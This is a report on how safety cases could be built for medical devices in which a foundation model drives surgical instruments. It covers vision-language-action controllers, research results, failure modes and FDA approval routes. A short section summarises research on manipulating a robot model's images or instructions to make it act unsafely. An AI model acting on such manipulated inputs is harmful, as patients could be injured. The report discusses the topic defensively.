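# Safety Cases for Foundation Models That Control Medical Devices

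## What a safety case is, and how a foundation model drives a device

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. This report covers medical devices in which such a model itself moves a surgical instrument or sets a dose.

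The running example is a hypothetical device that helps a surgeon remove a gallbladder through small incisions. The surgeon exposes the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood, then instructs the device to clip and cut both. A foundation model takes in the camera images and controls the clip applier and scissors while the surgeon watches with a stop control within reach. The model's worst likely mistake is to cut the common bile duct, which lies close by and drains bile from the liver.

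### Claim, argument and evidence

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Until then, regulators had mostly checked compliance with rules. Now the regulator set a goal, and each operator had to show how its own plant met it. The rationale was that the people who build a fast-changing technology keep up with it, while written standards fall behind. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The same reasoning makes them attractive for learned controllers, a technology that changes even faster.

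A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a result or document that bears on it, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough. For the gallbladder device, a very small safety case would have four lines:

- Context: adults having planned gallbladder removal, with one named robot and camera, and a surgeon watching throughout.
- Claim: in that context, the device is acceptably safe when it clips and cuts the cystic duct and artery.
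- Argument: serious harm at this step comes from cutting the wrong structure, from a clip that leaks, or from an instrument that tears nearby tissue, and each of these is rare enough.
- Evidence: trials on tissue and in patients, tests of the stop control, and the analysis that produced the list of harms.

A real safety case is far longer, because each part of the argument becomes a claim that needs its own support, and so on down to claims that a document can settle directly.

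Suppose a test report records that the device placed 198 of 200 clips correctly on pig tissue. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish whether pig ducts resemble inflamed human ones, whether two misses in 200 are few enough, or where those two clips went. The argument has to address these questions. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes the argument as the link between the documented evidence and the claim. A checklist records that the maker completed a set of steps, but a device can pass every item and still have a hazard that nobody put on the list.

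Two notations for safety cases are common. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents the case as a diagram that runs from claims down to evidence and marks the context each claim depends on. The British firm Adelard developed a simpler notation, which it describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. CAE has only the three elements in its name, and the writer can leave out the argument where the step from evidence to claim is obvious, though it seldom is for a learned controller.

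Safety cases have critics, and even Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that there is a lack of robust evidence that they work and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan showed.

### From camera image to motion

Most foundation models that move robots are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and an instruction into robot motions. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, a two-armed laboratory robot that uses surgical instruments to handle needles and cut artificial tissue.

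The cycle begins with encoding, in which the model converts images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction into lists of numbers that one network can combine. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the usual parts of these models. The combining network is nearly always a vision-language model that was trained on images and text from the internet before it was trained on any robot data. A small separate network is enough to encode the joint positions.

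A second and much smaller network, the decoder, then produces an action chunk: a run of future target positions for the arms and instruments, all predicted together. Su and colleagues use a method called flow matching. The decoder starts from a block of random numbers *z* and shifts it, little by little, in directions that it learned in training, until the block has become a movement *A*:

*A* = *z* + ∫ *v*(*x*, *τ*, *c*) d*τ*, with *τ* running from 1 to 0.

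Here *c* is the encoded images and instruction, *x* is the partly formed movement, and *v* is the learned direction. No further randomness enters, so *c* and *z* together determine the motion. A different *z* can give a different motion from the same picture, so a test may not repeat exactly unless it reuses the same *z*. Other VLAs generate their actions one symbol at a time, as a chatbot generates words.

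In the usual arrangement, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes, a conventional low-level controller, not the VLA, drives the motors to carry out the chunk. It compares each joint's position with the position the chunk specifies and corrects the motor, typically hundreds of times a second or more. It follows the target just as accurately when the target is bad.

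The parts therefore run at very different rates. Su and colleagues recorded their training data at 30 steps a second and let the robot carry out up to 25 steps before the model computed a new chunk. If the robot plays the steps back at the recorded speed, 25 of them last 0.83 seconds, so the large encoder runs little more than once a second. Fast control needs frequent updates, which are hard for large models to provide because they are slow. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) lists several ways to address this, including splitting the model into a heavy part for planning and a light part for generating actions.

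In the meantime the robot acts on old images. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for their average age. If the robot executes *H* steps of each chunk and then pauses for *L* steps while the model computes, the average action relies on an image that is (*H* − 1)/2 + *L* steps old. If the gallbladder device executes 25 steps per chunk at 30 steps a second, with a computing delay of 100 milliseconds, or three steps, the average is 12 + 3 = 15 steps, or half a second. The last action in each chunk relies on an image 0.9 seconds old, and by then the patient's breathing or a pull from another instrument may have moved a duct. Su and colleagues warn that continuing blindly when tissue slips or deforms can cause severe anatomical damage. Executing fewer steps per chunk keeps the images more current, but it requires more computing and causes jerks where one chunk meets the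 next.

The delay a task can tolerate has to be measured. An earlier benchmark rated 10 model runs a second as acceptable and 100 as high performance, without any test of how either rate affected success. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of delay in simulated household tasks with objects moving at 10 centimetres a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. These percentages do not apply to surgery, but the difference between the tasks is a reason to measure the effect of delay on clipping and on cutting separately.

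### A controller that fits on one line

Devices that act on patients without asking are not new. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery among its examples. Such a pump is a closed loop: a sensor measures glucose, the pump computes a dose, the dose changes the glucose, and the sensor measures again. In simplified form the rule that sets the dose, its control law, is

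insulin rate = basal rate + gain × (measured glucose − target), never below zero and never above a cap.

As an illustration, a pump might have a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, a target of 110 milligrams per decilitre, a gain of 0.01 and a cap of 3 units an hour. A reading of 180 gives 1 + 0.01 × 70 = 1.7 units an hour. The pump reaches its cap at a reading of 310, and no reading, however wrong, can raise the rate further. If the sensor sticks at a high value for an hour, the patient receives at most 3 units, 2 more than the basal amount. Commercial pumps use more elaborate control laws, but their engineers can still write them down and, given a model of how the body responds, work out on paper whether the loop will settle or oscillate. The model of the body will be imperfect, but the engineers know the control law exactly.

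Nothing comparable exists for a VLA. The *v* in the flow-matching formula above is a trained network, so although the formula looks like a control law, in practice engineers have to run the network to find out where it would send the scissors for a given image. They can still limit its output, as Su and colleagues did by capping their robot's speed and restricting its workspace. Such limits protect patients less in surgery than in a pump, because capping a dose directly limits the harm, while cutting the wrong duct slowly is as bad as cutting it quickly.

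### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's own page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. It is still a useful map. As the law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises it, the paper ranks what a device does in four steps:

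- it informs, for example with a risk score for future heart trouble;
- it directs, for example with a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
- it acts under a clinician's supervision;
- it acts with full autonomy.

A separate scale covers how bad the consequences of an error would be.

The paper's examples of action include prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. Someone usually still has to fill the prescription or carry out the orders. Actuation, a physical effect such as cutting or pumping, requires no such step. Agler identifies the resulting risk that the device may execute an error before the user can interrupt it.

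Three versions of the gallbladder device show the difference. A version that advises would outline the cystic duct on the surgeon's screen, and a wrong outline would do harm only if the surgeon followed it. A version that acts after approval would propose a place for the clip, wait for the surgeon's consent and then place it. The surgeon would approve the goal but not the 30 target positions a second that follow, which nobody could review one by one. A version that acts alone would also decide whether the anatomy was ready for clipping. The running example acts after approval, with the surgeon watching.

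For surgical robots the standard scale comes from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Remote-controlled instruments |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains | Software barriers that keep a tool out of a region |
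| 2 | Task autonomy | The human starts a task, the robot performs it, and the human monitors | Suturing along a line the surgeon indicates |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the human selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" |
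| 5 | Full autonomy | No human is needed | A robot that performs a whole operation |

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) later adjusted the scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, moving remote control up to level 1 and keeping level 0 for surgery without a robot. They ask who generates, selects, executes and monitors each action. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* traces these four functions to an international technical report on medical electrical equipment. Lee, Baker and colleagues found 49 surgical robots among FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023, of which 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a 2026 review, still uses the scale and reports that no system has reached level 5.

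The levels describe how the surgeon and device divide the work, not whether the device's behaviour is learned. *Surgery 4.0* assigns level 4 to laser eye surgery and to robots that mill bone, although both execute a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the plan. (Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3, so the boundaries between levels are not firm.) The gallbladder device is at level 2 on Yang's scale because the surgeon starts a defined task and monitors it. Lee and colleagues expect level 2 actions to be preprogrammed and predictable, but a VLA's actions are not preprogrammed. A safety case can therefore be much harder to make for a device at a lower level of autonomy than for one at a higher level.

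### Behaviour without a specification

For most medical software, the maker writes a specification of what the device must do, tests the device against it and uses the results to argue that the device is safe. A VLA has no complete specification to test against. Su and colleagues trained their robot on 80 successful demonstrations of each subtask, and its behaviour depends on what the network generalised from those and from its earlier training. A developer can specify the outcome, a closed clip on the cystic duct, but not the correct motion for every view of every patient. The pump's control law takes in a single glucose reading, while one 640-by-480-pixel colour image from one of the robot's cameras contains 921,600 numbers.

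The FDA's discussion paper does not fill this gap. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that the criteria for passing a test should follow from a device's design inputs, which are the written requirements it has to meet. Lenz adds that the FDA's paper never discusses how to write these requirements for a generative device, and that this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or assessment. For the gallbladder device, somebody must define a correct clip for a duct that is short, scarred or half hidden by fat before anyone can count 198 correct clips out of 200.

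The model can also do more than its intended use requires. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, generative devices are hard to regulate because they may accept open-ended inputs, perform many tasks and produce variable outputs, which makes the boundary of the intended use harder to find. Unlike an insulin pump, which can only pump insulin, the gallbladder device uses a model that began as a general one, and the decoding step described above always ends in a movement. If the camera shows bowel where the duct should be, or the instruction names an organ the maker never considered, the model still outputs a chunk of target positions, and the low-level controller will carry them out unless something else intervenes. The maker must therefore show that the device is safe enough inside its operating envelope, which is the set of patients, anatomy, tasks, equipment and conditions in which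 it may act. The maker must also show that the device will not act outside that envelope, which requires evidence beyond how well the model clips.

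## What these controllers have done so far and how they fail

### Clipping and cutting pig gallbladders

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) is the closest existing system to the gallbladder device. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it completed the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. The gallbladders were outside the body, and none had appeared in the training data.

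SRT-H runs on a da Vinci, a surgical robot that surgeons normally operate by remote control. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the system's two networks. Every 3 seconds, the high-level network processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that shows the inside of the body. It outputs the next task in words (such as "grab gallbladder"), a corrective instruction (such as moving the right arm to the right), and a flag for whether the robot has to correct itself. If it does, the low-level network receives the corrective instruction; otherwise, it receives the task. The low-level network combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists to produce about 2 seconds of motion.

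Ordinary demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them gets few examples of recovery. To address this, the *SRT-H* (2025) team included demonstrations in which the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then recovered and finished the task, according to the project page. The team trained on about 18,000 demonstrations in all. The public dataset *ImitateCholec* covers the same phase of the operation on a similar scale, with about 20 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders, divided into 17 tasks.

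The robot often used what it had learned about recovery, making an average of six corrections per operation according to ZME Science, or about 48 over the eight operations. The project page has videos of three. In one, the clip applier lines up with both tubes at once. In another, it overshoots the tube, and in the third, the grasper misses the gallbladder. Each time, the high-level network issued a correction and the robot went on to succeed. For a safety case, this is evidence that the robot can recover from such errors, but also that it makes them. The filmed errors also occurred before anything irreversible had happened. A cut can't be undone, and scissors can close well within the 3 seconds between runs of the high-level network.

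The robot succeeded in all eight trials, but people loaded the clips and swapped the tools. The high-level network chose the right next task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it chose the right corrective instruction only 70% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. The trials used organs outside the body, which don't bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate.

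*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical controllers in simulated video, counts the first clip in the same operation as a success only if the applier surrounds the cystic duct, closes and reopens, and the clip stays on the duct while the arms return to position. The criteria don't include a minimum distance from the common bile duct or a test for leaks, both of which a maker of the gallbladder device would need.

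SRT-H contains some pretrained components, but it learned only one phase of one operation, so it is a learned controller and not a foundation model in the sense used here. Foundation models have produced weaker results.

### Surgical foundation models

A surgical foundation model needs data from many operations and many robots, and until recently little existed. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 780 hours of video paired with recorded motion, from 20 kinds of robot and more than 50 institutions. Gallbladder removals make up 172 of those hours. The collection is lopsided because one company, CMR Surgical, contributed 489 hours of operations with its own robot.

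Nelson and colleagues then further trained GR00T-N1.6, a general-purpose VLA from the chip company NVIDIA, on the surgical data. They call the result GR00T-H and describe it as the first open VLA for medical robotics. In their main test, a robot had to place a suture in a silicone pad, from picking up the needle to tying the knot. GR00T-H finished 5 of 20 sutures. GR00T-N1.6 and the two other models they tested finished none.

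They also tested GR00T-H on 29 separate suturing steps on pork belly, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 64% of attempts overall. It picked up the needle and tied the knots every time, but it succeeded in only two of ten attempts at one thread-cutting step and three of ten at the other. The researchers suggest that the speed and precision of the cutting motion may be to blame. Thread is simpler to cut than a duct, so these results are a poor starting point for the gallbladder device.

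In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) trained four general-purpose VLAs on eight simulated surgical tasks and ran each model 50 times per task. One task was to place a clip on a named section of a blood vessel when several sections were possible. OpenVLA succeeded in 72% of runs and the other three models in 6% to 14%. But OpenVLA failed every run of the two tasks that involved several steps. No model succeeded in more than 2% of runs on the harder one, which was to pick up gauze, carry it to a bleeding site and put it down. Real grasping would probably be harder, because the simulator attaches an object to the gripper once certain conditions of position and motion are met and does not model the contact itself.

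Two other studies got better results from cutting, each by restricting what the model could do. Su and colleagues, whose two-armed robot appeared above, restricted how long it could act on one prediction. Their method generates each movement twice from slightly different random starting blocks, and for each future step *i* it computes

*δ*ᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ − *A*ᵢ⁽²⁾‖,

the distance between the two versions of that step. The robot carries out the first version until *δ* passes a fixed limit or jumps sharply from one step to the next. It then takes new images and computes a new movement. The idea is that a prediction which changes a lot after a tiny change in the random numbers is not one to follow blindly.

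With this method, the robot reached, lifted and cut off a piece of artificial tissue in 16 of 20 trials, up from 11. On a needle-handling task, successes rose from 11 to 12. Some of the gain may come simply from executing shorter stretches of movement. In a comparison with ten runs per setting, the robot completed the cut four times when it always executed the longest allowed stretch, six times with the best fixed length and seven times with an adaptive length.

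In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a controller that prepares a knee for an artificial joint, which takes six cuts through bone. They started with a general vision-language model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on records of 21 knee replacements. The model can only issue commands from a small vocabulary (move, align, cut), and software blocks invalid sequences, such as a cut before a valid alignment. In seven runs on an artificial knee, the robot made 36 of 42 cuts successfully. Four of the six kinds of cut succeeded in every run, and the other two each succeeded in four of the seven.

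The restriction on commands can't account for this by itself. Lu and colleagues gave OpenVLA the same vocabulary and blocking rules, but it made only 8 of the 42 cuts. A valid sequence of commands can still put the saw in the wrong place. Their measure of success also required the cut surfaces to lie within 1.5 millimetres of the plan only on average, so a cut with one deep gouge could still pass. Bone is also easier to work on than a duct, because it is rigid and a tracking system can follow its position throughout.

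### The first live animals

In September 2026 a learned controller removed the appendix from live rabbits. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. They trained the controller on these demonstrations and ran it on four other rabbits. It completed the operation in three, including the final cut by electrosurgery, which heats tissue by passing an electric current through it. The researchers believe no learned controller had used electrosurgery in a live animal before. All four rabbits the controller operated on were alive a week later.

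In the fourth rabbit, a safeguard on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the controller could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The controller was therefore in charge for about 66 seconds across three animals. The surgeon also helped by positioning the instruments at the start and pressing a key to tell the controller which phase the operation was in. Current could flow only if, among other conditions, the cutting jaw was closed and an operator had enabled the current.

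This controller uses a large pretrained network to process images, but it is not a VLA. Yee and colleagues did test 24 saved versions of GR00T-H in a simulated version of the task, and none ever closed a jaw on tissue. This was only one task on one simulator, but it is a reason not to assume that a surgical foundation model will transfer to a new operation after some extra training.

In the same simulator, they compared versions of their controller in which more or less of the image network could change during training. As more of it could change, the average error in predicting the surgeon's recorded motions fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of simulated runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the port where the instrument enters the body rose from 6% to 69%. A maker who chose the version with the lowest prediction error would have chosen the most dangerous one. A safety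 case for the gallbladder device would therefore need results from runs in which the model's own motions change what it sees next.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a foundation model cutting tissue in a human patient. Nelson and colleagues say that GR00T-H has to be tested in animals first.

### What patients can have today

The devices that regulators have authorised do much less. Agler gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro, which uses machine learning to recognise and track surgical instruments in the camera image and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre. A function of Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide also tracks instruments, but it only marks on the screen where one has left the view.

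In Maestro, a learned component leads to physical movement of the camera during surgery. Its task is narrow, and the surgeon can see at a glance whether the device is doing it. If the camera follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon gets a bad view and can stop. A bad view can contribute to an injury, but the camera does not cut tissue. With the gallbladder device, however, a clip on the wrong duct may look good on the screen, and a cut that follows it is permanent. The evidence that supports Maestro would therefore support very little of a safety case for the gallbladder device.

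Most surgical robots on the market have even less autonomy than Maestro. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* still places most commercial systems at level 0, which for remote-controlled robots corresponds to level 1 on Lee and colleagues' scale.

Research on camera control is further along. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports a system that managed the surgeon's view through complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. *BiliVLA* (2026) describes a VLA that steers an endoscope through the bile ducts, with an overall success rate of 85%. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) describes a model that takes spoken commands. The model succeeded in all ten attempts at focusing, showing an overview and stopping, but it found and followed an instrument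 tip in only eight of ten and levelled the horizon in five. So even with the camera, where mistakes do the least harm, the newest controllers are unreliable on some tasks.

### Unfamiliar scenes and equipment

Learned controllers tend to do worse when the scene differs from their training data. Nelson and colleagues tested this by changing the wound's shape and the lighting. GR00T-H's average success rate on three suturing tasks fell from about 73% to 54%, while that of ACT, a smaller model trained only on suturing data, fell from about 50% to 5%. Broad training seems to have partly protected GR00T-H, but its drop would still be unacceptable in an operating room.

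The equipment can change too. ACT completed three of ten sutures in the original benchmark, *SutureBot* (2025), but none of 20 when Nelson and colleagues ran it again. By then the instruments had worn, and the team had replaced some cameras with slightly different ones. Yee and colleagues had a similar problem with a network they had built to recognise the phase of the operation. With the endoscope they used on the live rabbits, its labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon had to press a key instead.

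Some changes do no harm. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, SRT-H kept working when researchers changed the robot's starting position and added a dye that looked like blood. But nobody can tell in advance which changes a model will tolerate, so a maker has to test them, including ordinary ones such as a new camera or a worn hinge.

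A model may also be unable to respond to unexpected events. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that GR00T-H cannot detect torn tissue, a failed instrument or a patient who moves.

### Wrong targets and misread instructions

A controller can carry out a movement well but apply it to the wrong thing, which is how the gallbladder device could cut the common bile duct. SRT-H's clip applier made this kind of error when it lined up with both tubes. Similar-looking objects make the problem worse. In SurgVLA-Bench, a model called π0 picked up a piece of gauze in 76% of runs when the gauze was the only object of interest, and in none when similar objects were nearby. Sun and colleagues trained the model separately for the two situations, so the difference reflects the training as well as the scene.

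A model can fail to carry out an instruction even when the surgeon's meaning is plain. When Sun and colleagues replaced "pick up" with "lift" in the command for the gauze task, the success rate of one model, π0.5, dropped noticeably, while OpenVLA's barely fell. π0.5 also did worse when the command included more detail, such as to pick up the gauze and not the needle. This is a problem because surgeons will naturally explain more fully after a robot gets a command wrong. The gallbladder device could avoid some of these failures by accepting only a few fixed commands.

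Fixed commands would not help if the mistaken instruction came from inside the system. SRT-H's low-level network acts on whatever sentence the high-level network sends it. The controller for the rabbit operations also needs the phase as an input. In simulation, it lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaw on tissue in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, and in 25% when a network trained on video of the demonstrations supplied the phase.

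### Errors that build up

Small errors can accumulate over a long task. In the suturing test, GR00T-H picked up the needle and passed it between its grippers in all 20 trials. It got the needle through the pad in 12 and finished the suture in 5.

The gallbladder device placed 198 of 200 clips correctly in the test, a rate of 99%. If that rate holds, errors are independent, and the device uses three clips on each of the two tubes, the chance that all six clips are correct is 0.99⁶, or about 94%. Roughly one operation in 17 would then have at least one misplaced clip.

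Errors are often not independent, because one step sets up the next. Su and colleagues found that their robot often left a needle slightly tilted after picking it up, which made it harder for the other arm to take. The same thing happened during cutting, when the tissue stretched under tension and the line of the cut moved while the robot was still following its old plan. The voice-controlled camera model has no memory and uses only the current image, so it can lose track of where it has searched or keep repeating the same correction.

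### Different outputs from the same input

Su and colleagues' method roughly indicates when a flow-matching model's motions depend most on its random starting numbers. In one trial they examined closely, while lifting tissue, the robot executed an average of 24 steps, out of a maximum of 25, before computing a new movement, compared with 17 while cutting. The two versions of the predicted movement therefore tended to separate sooner during the cut, when a deviation matters most.

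If the gallbladder device handles a difficult image correctly once, the success may be due to the random numbers it used. Repeating the test with the same numbers would not show that the device is reliable, because a tiny change in the image might still produce a different motion. It is safer to run the same scene many times with different starting numbers and look at the worst results as well as the average.

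### Manipulated images and instructions

The failures described so far are accidental, but someone could also cause one deliberately by tampering with the model's inputs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, reviewed 58 records of attacks on robots and related systems up to August 2026. Researchers have used manipulated inputs to make robots behave unsafely. Liu and colleagues also point out that a model that refuses a harmful request in words may still act unsafely.

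A conventional robot receives commands through a few fixed channels, so an attacker generally has to get into the control system. With a foundation model, an attacker may only need to manipulate information the model relies on. The number of published attacks reflects how much researchers have studied the subject and is weak evidence of how likely an attack on a hospital is. The gallbladder device's camera feed and instruction channel still need protection, just as its motor controls do.

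## Which approval route applies and what regulators ask for

A maker needs the FDA's permission to sell the gallbladder device in the United States. Each approval route has its own legal test, so the argument and evidence the maker needs to pass it depend on the route. The FDA does not generally require a safety case, although it has asked makers of infusion pumps for one.

### Classes and routes

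The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Every device must meet general controls, which are basic rules such as those on manufacturing and labelling. Most class I devices, such as ordinary surgical scissors, need little more. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls. The FDA writes these for a specific type of device, and they may include particular tests or warnings. Class III devices carry high risk.

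In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that a new device has the same intended use as a predicate, which is a similar device already legally on the market, and is as safe and effective. The new device may use different technology only if that technology raises no different questions about safety or effectiveness. Many makers can show all this with laboratory tests and no clinical trial.

A De Novo request is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no suitable predicate. The law puts a new type of device in class III by default, so the maker asks the FDA to move it to a lower class. The maker must show that general and special controls provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A successful request creates a new predicate, as Agler notes, so later makers can use the 510(k) route.

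Premarket approval (PMA) is the usual route for class III. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with a clinical trial, and cannot rely on a comparison with an existing device. A special route exists for devices that serve fewer than 8,000 patients a year, but gallbladder removal is far too common to qualify.

Surgical robots have mostly taken the 510(k) route. The maker of the da Vinci began with a PMA, but the FDA advised it to switch, and the robot reached the market in class II, according to *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a commercial guide from MedDeviceGuide. FDAnews' *FDA Workshop Examines RASD Challenges, Opportunities* recounts that the 510(k) comparison was with laparoscopic devices, long instruments that surgeons work by hand through small incisions. The comparison was plausible because the surgeon still controlled every movement of the robot.

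A device with some autonomy can still go through a 510(k). Maestro, which moves the surgeon's camera by itself, has an FDA number that begins with K, which marks it as a 510(k) device. MedDeviceGuide also lists five surgical robots that came through De Novo, including AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a path the surgeon has planned.

### Why autonomy can change the class

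Agler, a deputy director in the FDA's office for surgical devices, warns that adding autonomy to a class II device may change its classification, so that it may need a PMA. The gallbladder device could be an example. In December 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide, the FDA extended the clearance of one da Vinci model to gallbladder removal. Suppose a maker adds a foundation model that places the clips and makes the cuts. The instruments and the operation stay the same, but the maker now has to show that the device can tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct, which nobody had to show for the da Vinci because the surgeon made that judgement. This is a different question about safety, so the da Vinci would probably not qualify as a predicate.

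That leaves De Novo and PMA, and the choice depends on whether the FDA could write adequate special controls. With AquaBeam, a test can compare the tissue removed with the surgeon's plan. For the gallbladder device, the FDA would have to write tests that this model, and any later manufacturer's model, must pass before it may cut a duct. Such tests need an agreed definition of a correct clip, which does not exist yet, so the first device of this kind seems more likely to need a PMA. The surgeons' society SAGES complains more broadly that the present device classes suit products with fixed functions, not instruments that incorporate AI.

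On any route, the FDA will expect the maker to deal with the risks that autonomy adds. Agler lists the risks that surgeons will defer to the system when it is wrong, or reject it and lose the benefit. A device that takes over work may reduce the surgeon's fatigue, but a surgeon with less to do may lose track of the operation and intervene too late. Agler also lists remedies, including bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies and human factors testing, which examines how people actually use a device. The FDA has separate guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, in which a device measures a body function and adjusts treatment to match.

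Because the device's class is uncertain, the maker should ask the FDA early through a pre-submission, a formal request for advice. The FDA aims to give written feedback within 70 days. An early answer could save the maker from running laboratory tests for a 510(k) and then learning that it needs a clinical trial.

### Draft guidance for surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on premarket submissions for robotically assisted surgical devices. FDA guidance describes what the agency would like to see but does not bind manufacturers, and a draft is open to comment before the agency finalizes it. The draft appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by the insurer Medmarc.

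The FDA's 50-page draft guidance covers surgical robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It excludes autonomous robots and robots whose surgeon works from outside the operating room, although the FDA states that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. Its subjects include system stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

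The gallbladder device does not fit clearly within this scope, because a surgeon supervises it throughout but a model chooses each movement. A maker might argue that supervision brings the device within the draft, but following the draft would do little to show that the device is safe, because a robot could meet every recommendation for remote-controlled instruments and still clip the wrong duct.

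Much of the draft is still useful to the maker because the device has motors, instruments and conventional software that can fail in ordinary ways. Other parts, such as the treatment of latency, would need adapting. In a remote-controlled robot, latency is mainly the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument. The gallbladder device also has a delay between capturing an image and acting on it, which averaged half a second in the earlier calculation. A robot that responds to a surgeon's hand almost at once could therefore still act on an outdated view when the model is in control.

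Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align it with other guidance and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Lighter cybersecurity requirements would be hard to justify for a device that an attacker might influence through its images or instructions. Clear rules on simulation would greatly help the maker, because simulation is the only inexpensive way to run a learned controller thousands of times.

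### The December 2026 workshop

The FDA turned to the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its aim was to learn from makers, clinicians, patients and others how to evaluate the benefits and risks of autonomous and remotely operated devices, according to FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). (The same page explains that federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order, so a search of FDA documents needs both terms.)

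Medmarc reports that the planned discussions covered terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy. The inclusion of terminology suggests that this work is at an early stage. The September draft's coverage already depends on whether a robot is supervised or autonomous, and the gallbladder device shows that this distinction is unclear.

RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that advances in several fields have sped up the development of their autonomous capabilities. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. This public money is adding to the pace of development, so makers may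 have devices ready for review before the FDA has guidance for them.

### Draft guidance for AI-enabled software

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance that would apply to the model inside the gallbladder device. The draft covers marketing submissions for AI-enabled device software and the management of that software over its lifetime. Among other things, the FDA recommends that makers describe the model, the data behind it, how they validated it and how they will monitor its performance.

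The FDA's guidance on AI is still a draft nearly two years later. MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to finish it in fiscal year 2026 only if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing both this guidance and the one on surgical robots is now a top priority for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

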